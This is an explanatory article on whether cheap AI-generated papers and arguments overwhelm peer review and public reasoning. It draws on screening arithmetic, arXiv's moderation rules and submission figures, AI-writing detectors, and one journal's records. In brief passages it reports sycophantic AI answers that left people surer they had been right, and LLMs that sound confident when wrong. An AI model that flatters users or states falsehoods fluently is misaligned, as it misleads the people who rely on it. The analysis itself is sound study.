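# Whether AI-generated arguments can degrade collective reasoning and scientific judgement

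## How arguments are checked, and what cheap arguments change

Most of what people believe about science or public affairs rests on somebody else's checking. A doctor who reads that a drug works does not rerun the trial. She relies on the researchers, the journal, and colleagues who would probably have objected if something were wrong. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can now produce research papers, mathematical proofs and political arguments faster than people can check them. Since ChatGPT introduced LLMs to a wide public in late 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether they make scientific communities and voters worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such a decline "epistemic erosion" and class it with the harms that can arise even when no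 single system has behaved badly.

The argument for expecting harm has four steps. First, AI makes plausible arguments easy to produce, where "plausible" means that an argument looks sound to its intended reader on the inspection that reader normally gives it, whether or not it is sound. Second, checking arguments still takes a lot of work. Third, as a result, more unsound claims get past the checkers, or more sound ones go unread. Fourth, the group that relies on the checkers therefore ends up with worse beliefs.

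Each step in this argument could be wrong. The extra arguments may be good. Checking may also take less effort, since AI systems that write arguments can also read them. Journals may maintain their standards by rejecting more papers. Readers who learn that polished writing takes little effort may stop being persuaded by polish, although that causes errors of its own. The cases below, from preprint servers to public consultations, compare these steps with what happened.

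### Who does the checking

Scientists often make a result public by posting a preprint, a research paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. The large preprint servers are arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and they screen submissions lightly.

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor either rejects the paper without review (a desk rejection) or invites reviewers, who usually work unpaid. Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that to check a paper's claims, a reviewer must pick out the central ones, find the evidence for each, work out the author's unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can sometimes form a first view of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract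 and a figure. Checking its validity usually takes longer, and everyone who wants to be sure of it has to repeat the work.

Apart from any damage from AI, peer review already takes a lot of expert time and is far from reliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 30,709 submissions in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that reviewing them took about 184,000 expert hours, or six hours a paper, and that three-quarters of those hours went to papers the conference rejected. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the second committee rejected half of what the first accepted.

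Mathematicians check a proof by following it line by line or, increasingly, by having a program check a version written in a formal language. Public debate has no editor, but opponents reply, journalists and fact-checkers look into some claims, and officials read citizens' comments on proposed rules. All these settings have a limited checking capacity, which is the amount of competent inspection, by people or machines, that a community can give to new claims in a given time.

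An LLM produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its basic training rewards text that resembles what people write, which is why LLMs learned to write fluent prose early and easily. Developers then train the system further towards answers that people rate highly, and many products can also search documents or use other software.

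AI-writing detectors estimate how much of a text an LLM wrote. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, built one by having an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. A later abstract whose vocabulary is closer to the rewritten set was probably written with an LLM's help. The method covers only abstracts, and the researchers concede that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the LLM's text. Word use also changes over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that "delve", a well-known mark of ChatGPT's style, was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Detectors are therefore useful for estimating totals across thousands of papers but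 less certain for any single text. They also don't measure whether a text's claims are true.

### A screening example

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and its reviewers accept 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. Readers then see 270 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so 79% of the papers they see are sound. The table shows what happens when another 1,000 papers are submitted.

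| Case | Sound papers submitted | Unsound papers submitted | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Sound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 700 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 1,000 unsound papers added | 300 | 1,700 | 270 | 170 | 61% |
| Same, and hurried reviewers pass 20% of unsound papers | 300 | 1,700 | 270 | 340 | 44% |
| 1,000 papers added, 800 of them sound | 1,100 | 900 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
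| Same, with hurried reviewers | 1,100 | 900 | 990 | 180 | 85% |

The odds that an accepted paper is sound equal the odds that a submitted paper is sound, here 3 to 7, multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates for sound and unsound papers, here 90 to 10. Adding many bad papers lowers the first number, and rushed reviewing lowers the second. If reviewers keep their standard, any added batch that is more than 30% sound raises the share of accepted papers that are sound. If the batch also makes reviewers rush, it has to be about 62% sound to keep that share from falling.

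When most submissions are sound, rejecting sound papers becomes a more common mistake than accepting unsound ones. In the fourth row, reviewers accept 90 unsound papers and reject 110 sound ones. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the related point that screening itself does harm when good work is common. It also concludes that each way AI affects the value of peer review could raise or lower that value, depending on the conditions.

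The example assumes that the journal always receives 300 sound papers, but real authors may stop submitting as more junk gets through. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) defines the credibility of a journal's endorsement as the share of endorsed papers that are genuine, which is roughly the last column of the table. Careful authors submit because they value the endorsement. As junk gets through, the endorsement becomes less valuable, some careful authors stop submitting, and the genuine share falls further. In the paper's model, this decline can be sudden, because the state in which careful authors submit disappears once the amount of junk passes a certain level.

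*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) also models how the supply of reviewers responds. The editor cannot see a paper's quality but can see its scope, or how much it attempts. Ambitious projects used to be harder for weaker researchers than for stronger ones, so scope helped the editor tell them apart. Once AI makes ambition easy to imitate, the editor has to demand more scope to distinguish them, and reviewers have to spend time checking all of it. Reviewers also offer fewer hours when those hours achieve less. Past some point, making papers easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would never lower verified knowledge in the model. Better checking tools raise it whether or not the editor can see quality. Neither model estimates how close a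 real journal is to these problems.

Achim reports that submissions to Elsevier, the largest of the scientific publishers he covers, rose by about a fifth in 2025, to more than 4.2 million. He also cites data from a major submission system in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled in the same data. If the two changes cover the same years, researchers agreed to about as many reviews at the end as at the start, or slightly more, so reviewing capacity fell per paper but not in total. The downward trend also began before LLMs. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

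### A second example: what a good argument is worth

Few people check most of what they read. They judge its soundness, which is hard to see, by easily seen signals of quality such as polished prose.

If good-looking arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a reader who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 80% on seeing such an argument. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 100 would have a good-looking argument, and 80 of those would be true. If AI raised the shares to 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, 160 claims would have such an argument but only 90 of them would be true, so seeing one should raise the reader's belief only to 56%.

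In this example, true claims are better defended than before but harder to recognise, because a good defence no longer reliably distinguishes them from false ones. Someone who believes every claim that comes with a good-looking argument, and disbelieves the rest, goes from being right 80% of the time to 60%. Readers who haven't noticed the change are too confident, while those who have noticed give too little weight to arguments that are in fact correct. Only people who work through the argument itself avoid both problems, and doing so again takes up checking capacity.

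Kusumegi and colleagues found something like this in real papers. Among preprints without signs of LLM help, those with more complex writing (longer sentences and words) were more likely to be published later in a peer-reviewed venue, but among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal, not just a weaker link. Publication is a rough measure of soundness, and the data stop in June 2024, when the models were much weaker. The researchers also say they have not shown cause and effect. But there is separate evidence that polish sways expert readers. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers more highly after their language had been edited, though clearer prose may also have made the contribution easier to see.

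How much science as a whole has changed is less clear. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers who take up LLMs then post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that about a thousand words had shifted in frequency, while the variety of vocabulary, the structure of papers and the spread of topics mostly continued on their earlier trends. These findings are compatible with each other. We would expect more papers of the usual appearance if imitation had become easier or if honest researchers had become faster, so measures of how papers look cannot separate these two explanations.

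### What to count

The most obvious of four measurable outcomes is false acceptance, in which an unsound claim passes the check meant to stop it. It is hard to count because somebody has to find the error afterwards, and the errors that matter most are the ones nobody finds. Bichler and Gopal report one small direct test, from a journal that AI agents had founded. Its referees, who saw only the text, let through 5 of 16 flawed drafts and 6 of 16 corrected versions. With pass rates that close, passing the check hardly improves the odds that a draft is sound.

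Delay or loss of sound work is easier to overlook because the affected papers never appear in print. If the journal in the screening example has room for only 340 papers and chooses at random among the 440 that pass, it rejects about 61 sound papers that it would once have published. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) reports a simulation that also assumes rising submissions and fixed space, and in it backlogs build up and desk rejections become extreme. This result depends on the fixed space, since much of the backlog would go away if journals could add space in step with submissions.

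Checking arguments takes people's time even when it works perfectly. Authors also spend time checking the output of their own AI tools. Achim cites a survey of scientists who say AI saves them time, in which 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking what it produced.

Finally, referees are less likely to all miss the same flaw when they judge independently. Suppose each of three referees has a 40% chance of missing a flaw. If they work separately, all three miss it about 6% of the time. If all three paste the paper into the same LLM and go by its answer, and the LLM also misses 40% of flaws, all three miss it 40% of the time, though the editor still sees three favourable reports. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, warn for this reason that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking still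 to be done on AI contributions that people have already built into later claims.

### Has generation outrun checking?

The idea that nonsense takes less effort to produce than to refute is older than LLMs. Many people call it Brandolini's law, and *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, traces it to an evening when Brandolini watched Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on an Italian talk show. The post also raises the important question of when the law is true.

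According to Ma, a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise, data and a good deal of time, which kept out many people who had nothing to report. Peer review developed with this unplanned filter in place. AI has removed much of the work of producing a paper but little of the work of checking one, so science can accumulate papers, reviews and surveys that look legitimate but that nobody can rely on, which Ma calls "epistemic pollution". Monperrus says an AI can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one.

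Ma gives two reasons to doubt that the checking can be left to AI. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers, and careless authors gain from anything that gets through, so they will keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. And one improvement in generation can produce any number of extra papers, whereas a checker has to be run on each one. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because running a program on each paper is a burden only if each run takes a lot of computing or a human has to confirm the verdicts. Ma does argue that AI's verdicts on papers written in prose are poor, and cites tests in which AI missed most significant errors, but at least one of those tests dates from 2025, which is old for this field. He proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" beside each paper, a map of which evidence supports which claim, so that a person or a program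 can check one link at a time. He calls the benefit a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The imbalance between the effort of producing an argument and the effort of checking it surely differs by subject. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points to tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as Sudoku, and expects AI to become strongest at them. On that view, the imbalance should matter least where a program can confirm the answer, and most for long arguments in prose.

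*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) coins the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. People take fluency and confidence as signs of truth. In a classic mock-trial study, for example, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible. LLMs are fluent and confident even when they are wrong. The three researchers argue that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, and that better models make it worse.

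One claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, that LLMs lack any genuine reasoning, is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe some 17 million lines of AI-generated code put forward as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the prime numbers. Independent researchers reported that the code passes the proof-checking program Lean. That confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions, but mathematicians must still judge whether these capture the intended problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about readers does not depend on how well AI reasons. The same code illustrates their argument, because the researchers who ran it expect that understanding it may take years. Still, the doctor who relies on her journal also accepts correct answers without doing the work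 herself, and this becomes dangerous when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI's effect on reasoning to be mixed but probably positive overall. They use community notes on the social network X as a model. These are short corrections that appear under a post once readers of differing politics have rated them helpful. AI could write such notes faster and for far more claims. It could also point out manipulation, including by other AI systems, and discuss a hard question for as long as a person wants. If a system builds a record of accurate forecasts, people might also trust it on questions that can't be settled as clearly.

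They also expect competition to favour honest models, on the stated assumption that users prefer honesty. That assumption is open to doubt. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite experiments on personal advice in which agreeable AI answers left people more convinced that they had been right all along, and people may well come back for such answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that anyone could soon hire the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists to defend any falsehood. They worry too that people will respond by becoming stubborn towards arguments in general, like the reader at 56% discussed earlier, and will then ignore useful AI advice.

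Much of the disagreement depends on what a check costs and how many readers share that cost. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that an AI-written context note costs roughly 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Marking up everything that one person reads in an hour would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Per reader, a specialised paper with a dozen readers is therefore expensive to check compared with a viral claim, although prices may fall. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) expects that once AI does more of the research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly. The group's main concerns are social, namely that people may not use such tools at all, or may trust distorted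 copies over the good ones.

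## arXiv: submissions outgrow volunteer screening

The physicist Paul Ginsparg set up arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, in 1991. It now holds more than 3 million papers. Its monthly submission counts go back to the beginning, which makes it a good place to see whether papers now arrive faster than people can check them.

### What the moderators check

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover. There were 205 of them in 2023, and Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number at about 300 in October 2026. Before arXiv posts a paper, they consider whether the author chose the right subject category, whether the paper has the form of a scholarly article, and whether it offers original research that others in the field would want to read. They can move it to another category, hold it for a closer look or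 decline it. They do not work through the derivations or rerun the analysis, and authors get no comments on their work.

Ginsparg calls this "career review". He told Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientists' work, that an experienced moderator could often tell at a glance whether an author knew the field. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong, for instance, would fail if the author didn't seem to understand why the claim was so improbable. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day this way.

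A quick look at each submission was meant to spare volunteers a careful reading, but it became unreliable once an LLM could write a convincing abstract for anybody. Ginsparg's son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, without supplying any technical content, he had a formatted paper with figures and references, plus instructions for submitting it to arXiv. According to Ginsparg, the abstract and single paragraphs of such a paper can look reasonable. Only someone who tries to follow the logic finds that whole steps are missing, or that the author never returns to the large claims of the introduction.

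### The rise in submissions

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own totals for September of 2016, 2024 and 2026. In the table below, the figure for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is from Cutts, the September 2025 figure is from Singh, and the October 2026 figure is from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

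| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| November 2022 | 17,271 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, by 26% in the year to September 2025, and by 55% in the year after that. If growth had stayed at about 10% a year after September 2024, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) attributes most of the growth to AI, and it is hard to think of another cause that would act so fast.

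arXiv also reports that one part of the server grew sixfold in those two years, though accounts differ on which part. Gault (2026), a journalist at the news site 404 Media, writes that it was computer science. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprinting who objects to arXiv's latest rule, writes that it was cs.AI, the AI category within computer science. The totals fit only Avasthi's version. arXiv as a whole gained about 19,800 papers a month, so unless other fields shrank, computer science could have grown sixfold only from a base of under 4,000. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimate that arXiv posted some 153,000 computer-science papers in 2025, or nearly 13,000 a month.

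arXiv's capacity to check papers also grew, but by less than submissions. In 2023 arXiv received about 85 papers a month for each moderator, and by September 2026 it received about 135. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, compared with about 2,500 a month in 2023. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, the number of tickets grew considerably faster than the number of submissions.

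Ginsparg also told Singh that the rejection rate had long been low and stable but climbed sharply from 2023, mainly because of new submitters. In July 2026 arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for review had risen faster, but he gave no percentages. Many held papers are rejected after a person has spent time on them.

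The monthly totals probably leave out rejected papers. In March 2026 arXiv's official chart, *Monthly Submissions*, listed 2,980,812 submissions since 1991. Adding the 2,431 papers that arXiv had taken over from elsewhere gives exactly the number of papers available to read, which doesn't include rejected ones. If the monthly totals do exclude rejected papers, moderators handle more papers than the table shows, and the gap has widened as rejections have increased.

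Sound papers wait longer when moderators are busy. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in October 2026 that good papers can be delayed "for days or weeks". Such delays were probably unusual, at least until the summer. Most papers still appeared after one or two working days, and the overall wait had shown no sustained rise up to July 2026. The long delays seem to affect the minority of papers that moderators hold, some of which are good.

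These figures don't show how many posted papers are wrong. Moderators don't check whether papers are correct, and a higher rejection rate could mean that more bad papers arrive, that moderators have become stricter, or both. The growth in posted papers is equally ambiguous, since honest researchers who work faster with AI also post more. To measure the change in errors, referees would have to check random samples of papers from before and after 2022, which would take far more time than moderation.

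### Surveys and position papers

arXiv's first response came on October 31, 2025. In computer science it stopped posting surveys, reviews and position papers (which argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv's explanation, as the news site The Decoder reported it, was that such papers used to be rare and good but had become one of the easiest things to produce with AI. Many amounted to little more than an "annotated bibliography". Turning them away would leave moderators more time for research papers.

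arXiv published no data to support this, so Elazar and Antoniak tested it. They had an LLM sort papers into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and everything else, then ran two AI-writing detectors on the titles and abstracts. One of these, the commercial program Pangram, flagged 43.3% of the computer-science reviews from 2025 and 23.3% of the other papers. The second, which estimates the AI share of a whole batch of papers from the adjectives in them, gave 28.2% and 18.9%. Pangram flagged none of the papers from 2020 to 2022 that they tried it on, so false alarms are probably rare. The 43.3% is less exact than it looks, because they ran Pangram on only 100 computer-science papers a month, and probably only about a hundred of the year's sample were reviews. Still, both detectors put reviews ahead in every year from 2023 to 2025, so arXiv was right that AI writing is more common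 in them.

But there are far fewer reviews than other papers. For 2025 the two researchers estimate 4,783 AI-written reviews in computer science and 26,801 AI-written papers of other kinds. Multiplying their percentages by their totals gives somewhat larger numbers, about 5,200 and 33,000, with a similar ratio. Even if arXiv had turned away every review, about 85% of the AI-written papers would have remained. The researchers conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

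That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Elazar and Antoniak asked arXiv for data on rejected papers but did not get any, so they could study only the papers that arXiv had posted. If moderators had already been rejecting AI-written surveys in large numbers, those surveys took up time but do not appear in the count. A review was also nearly twice as likely as another paper to be flagged, so the rule removes more AI writing per rejected paper than a general restriction would. arXiv had complained about surveys with no ideas in them, which a detector cannot identify. It also can't distinguish a paper that an LLM wrote from one that an LLM polished. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of the full texts, so many authors had apparently used an LLM for the abstract and much less for the rest.

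The rule's burden on authors is easier to establish, and it varies widely by field. Reviews and position papers made up 49% of the papers in Computers and Society, the category for work on education, safety and the social effects of computing, but only about 2% in computer vision. Authors can still post a review article once a journal has accepted it, but they have to wait for peer review first, and avoiding that wait is the main reason to post a preprint.

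### New authors and unchecked AI output

Until January 21, 2026, first-time arXiv authors needed only an email address from a university or similar institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them (Library Learning Space, 2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who then chaired the editorial council, gave a rise in fraudulent submissions as the reason. The email requirement had also become a weak test, since alumni and hospital staff often have institutional addresses, and the LLM that Ginsparg's son consulted had recommended registering with one.

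Ginsparg had traced the surge mainly to new submitters, so this rule at least applied to the right group. Some of them submit in good faith because an LLM has persuaded them that they made a discovery, and a colleague's frank opinion may help them more than a rejection. But getting an endorsement depends on contacts as well as competence. A capable researcher at a small institution or outside academia may have to ask strangers, who have little reason to read the paper. The rule also moves some of the checking from moderators to endorsers without reducing it. It did not stop the growth in submissions either. In March, arXiv received more than 30,000 papers in a month for the first time, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

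arXiv also began to require an English version of every paper, a change it had announced in November 2025. One reason was that moderators cannot judge papers in languages they do not read. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for arXiv.

Since May 2026, authors have faced a one-year ban from arXiv if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote. Dietterich's examples were references to papers that do not exist and remarks the LLM had addressed to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note to replace made-up data with real numbers. He argued that if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that this was stricter enforcement of existing standards rather than a new rule. After the year, authors can ask to return. arXiv requires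 some of them to submit only peer-reviewed work at first, usually until they have submitted three such papers.

The ban requires such strong evidence that few careful authors are at risk. Anna Abalkina, who researches paper mills at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed it as aimed mainly at the mills. But the same standard lets anyone avoid the ban by deleting the stray remarks and checking that the references exist, however empty the argument. Software can do both, so the ban is likely to catch fewer bad papers as AI tools improve, even if the number of bad papers stays the same.

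Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the problem of scale. By one estimate, authors will post thousands of arXiv papers with invented references every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals, and if they pursue only a few cases, the threat will be a weak deterrent. If arXiv acted on one offence in fifty, the expected penalty for each offence would be about a week without access. It would be smaller for a paper mill, which can submit under other names.

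### Two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited submitters in every field to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris explained that before AI, one person could write only so many papers, and moderators could restrict the few who went far beyond that practical limit. AI has removed that limit. She described the cap as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which was unfair to everyone else. arXiv complained in particular about thin papers, "salami" papers (one study sliced into several), and dense AI-written text.

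A program can enforce the cap by counting submissions, which is a clear advantage over the May ban. The cap also gives people who split a study into several papers a reason to combine them. But counting doesn't measure quality, and Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the strain, arXiv should act against those few. The cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so an author whose paper is rejected by mistake still loses half a month's allowance.

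arXiv's monthly cap does little harm to most honest authors, because a paper counts only against the person who submits it and co-authors can take turns. Telescoper expects large collaborations to do this. Even very productive researchers could stay within the cap. Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* cites a 2018 Nature article on more than 9,000 authors who had published at least 72 papers in a year, a number that three submitters could post between them. People who work alone can't share submissions and have to wait for the next month once they reach the cap. Unfortunately, paper mills can rotate submitters just as easily as honest co-authors.

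arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap. That was 4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day because October is a day longer. Growth had averaged up to 5% a month since March, so it may have slowed, though a single month is weak evidence. The cap was never likely to reduce the total by much, since about 21,000 people submitting within the limit could reach October's figure, and more submitters could push it far higher. The total didn't fall, which suggests that the heaviest submitters had accounted for only a modest share of papers, or that they passed their papers to colleagues. They could still have taken up a large share of moderators' time, which is the problem Dietterich described, but arXiv's total doesn't measure that.

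Cutts argues that slowing down is good in itself and that more publication does not mean more progress. She compares the cap to a pen-pal app that delays every letter, and says the delay made her think harder about what she wrote. Her argument is persuasive for authors who care what readers think of them, but less so for those who want a longer list of publications, because they lose nothing by sending their two weakest papers. Several journals and conferences have introduced similar limits.

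Avasthi argues that arXiv should not decide what is ready to share. Preprints are useful partly because authors can post a negative result or a small improvement in method that no journal wants, and limiting the number of submissions discourages those papers. The cognitive scientist Hahn makes a related complaint in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* (2026), after arXiv rejected one of her papers as lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". She replies that even journals' decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of quality, and that researchers could publish first and let the field check the work. This would work better if readers treated preprints as unchecked. Richardson points out that in computer science, having a paper on arXiv has become a mark of status, so people have a reason to post papers that nobody will read closely.

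Avasthi would rather see arXiv use AI to screen submissions. Authors could attach their data, code and records of what their AI tools did, and programs could check whether the statistics follow from the data. arXiv would post papers with these records quickly and hold the rest for closer review. Honest researchers mostly have such records already, and a paper mill would find them harder to fake than prose, but theoretical papers have few to attach. arXiv has had trouble with much simpler tools. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are many possible detectors, but testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

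## Organization Science: a journal's records before and after ChatGPT

arXiv's moderators ask whether a submission looks like research. Journal editors also have to judge whether it is any good, and they keep a record of each decision. Organization Science, a leading journal on how companies and other organisations work, appears to be the first to have searched its own records for the effects of AI. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 new submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, with the almost two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline. All four researchers edit the journal, so they could include rejected papers, which Elazar and Antoniak could not get from arXiv.

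### How Pangram scores a text

Like Elazar and Antoniak, the editors used Pangram, a neural network that detects AI writing. It splits a long text into windows of about 400 words and scores each from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). For a full manuscript, the editors averaged these scores, which gives roughly the share of the text that reads like AI. An abstract usually fits in one window, and its score combines Pangram's confidence that the author used AI with its estimate of how much of the text AI affected, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that AI wrote half the abstract. The editors sorted abstracts into four bands, from under 15% (little or no AI writing) to over 70% (mostly AI).

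Pangram's makers trained it to make false alarms much rarer than misses. In a 2025 test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, it flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. At one false alarm in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about seven of the 6,957 abstracts. Seven errors would hardly change a total but would matter a great deal to the people wrongly flagged, so Gartenberg and colleagues report only totals. The AI texts in the test came entirely from LLMs, so the test is weaker evidence of Pangram's accuracy in the middle bands, where a person and an LLM probably shared the writing.

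Pangram also detects AI use only in a paper's wording, so a paper will score near zero if the researcher has an LLM analyse her data but writes the text herself. The four editors used AI for code, an outline and some phrasing, and their article scored 8.8%.

The study scored only 230 manuscripts in full because scoring all of them would have cost too much. Papers with high-scoring abstracts also scored high on average in every other section, especially the introduction and theory. But individual papers varied a good deal, and some had an abstract that looked human-written and a body that looked AI-generated.

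### More papers, and harder to read

Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023 (leaving out both Decembers). ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so the comparison mostly captures later growth. The COVID-19 pandemic had raised submissions by 20%. By February 2026, more than half of new submissions scored 15% or higher.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to AI because the number of papers in the lowest band fell while the other three bands grew. But the lowest band would also have shrunk and the others grown if every author had written the same papers as before and started drafting them with an LLM, even though AI would not have added any papers. The bands show who was using AI, but the case that it caused the extra papers depends more on timing.

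The editors measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 206.8 minus 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Long words lower it quickly. The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations below the average in January 2021. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. This comparison covers only two single months, and the fall over the whole period was smaller. The table gives the results by band for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

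| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Average reading ease, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | +0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Papers with little AI writing were about as readable as the journal's earlier submissions, so the decline in readability came from the AI-assisted ones. The prose in those papers was not clearly worse overall, since it had more jargon and abstract nouns such as "operationalization" but also fewer passives, less hedging and more specifics.

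### What the editors did with the papers

At Organization Science, a deputy editor first decides whether a paper deserves review. If it does, a senior editor who knows the subject either rejects it or sends it to reviewers. The best result for a new paper is normally an invitation to revise and resubmit.

Editors rejected without review 62% of papers scoring above 30%, compared with 43% of those below. The article's text gives this gap as nearly 30 percentage points, but its table shows 19. Papers in the top band were about a quarter as likely as those in the lowest to get an invitation to revise. Of the 144 top-band papers that went to review, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation, presumably because they were recent. If those get invitations at the same rate as the other 98, the invitation rate for the band will still be under 5%.

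The screening let few heavily AI-written papers through. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were responding to weak content and mostly didn't recognise the writing as AI. But their only measure of quality is the editors' decisions, so the same rejections serve as evidence both that the papers were bad and that the editors were good at spotting bad papers. Nobody had independent experts reread a sample, so it is unknown how often the editors accepted bad papers or rejected good ones.

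When the editors compared an author's more AI-written papers with that author's other papers, AI writing no longer predicted rejection. Perhaps authors with weaker work rely on AI more, and the AI text itself does little harm. The editors say they can't tell whether the weaker work or the AI text explains the rejections. They add that the answer makes little difference to the journal, which has to deal with the papers either way.

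### Do researchers write more with AI?

One journal's records can't show whether AI makes a researcher more productive, since they contain only what she sends to that journal. Kusumegi, Ginsparg and colleagues followed authors across 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, leaving out the core AI fields, which were growing fast anyway. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which their detector flagged one of her abstracts. They then compared her output before and after that month with that of similar authors whom the detector never flagged. The 36% rise on arXiv comes from this comparison.

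Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption inflates the result. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before her first flag contains no flagged papers. Months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers, averaging 0.7 if her papers arrive at random. Afterwards she returns to her usual one a month, so she appears 43% more productive even though her underlying rate never changed. In general, if the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the apparent rise is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1. When the three economists replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got about as large a rise as with the detector.

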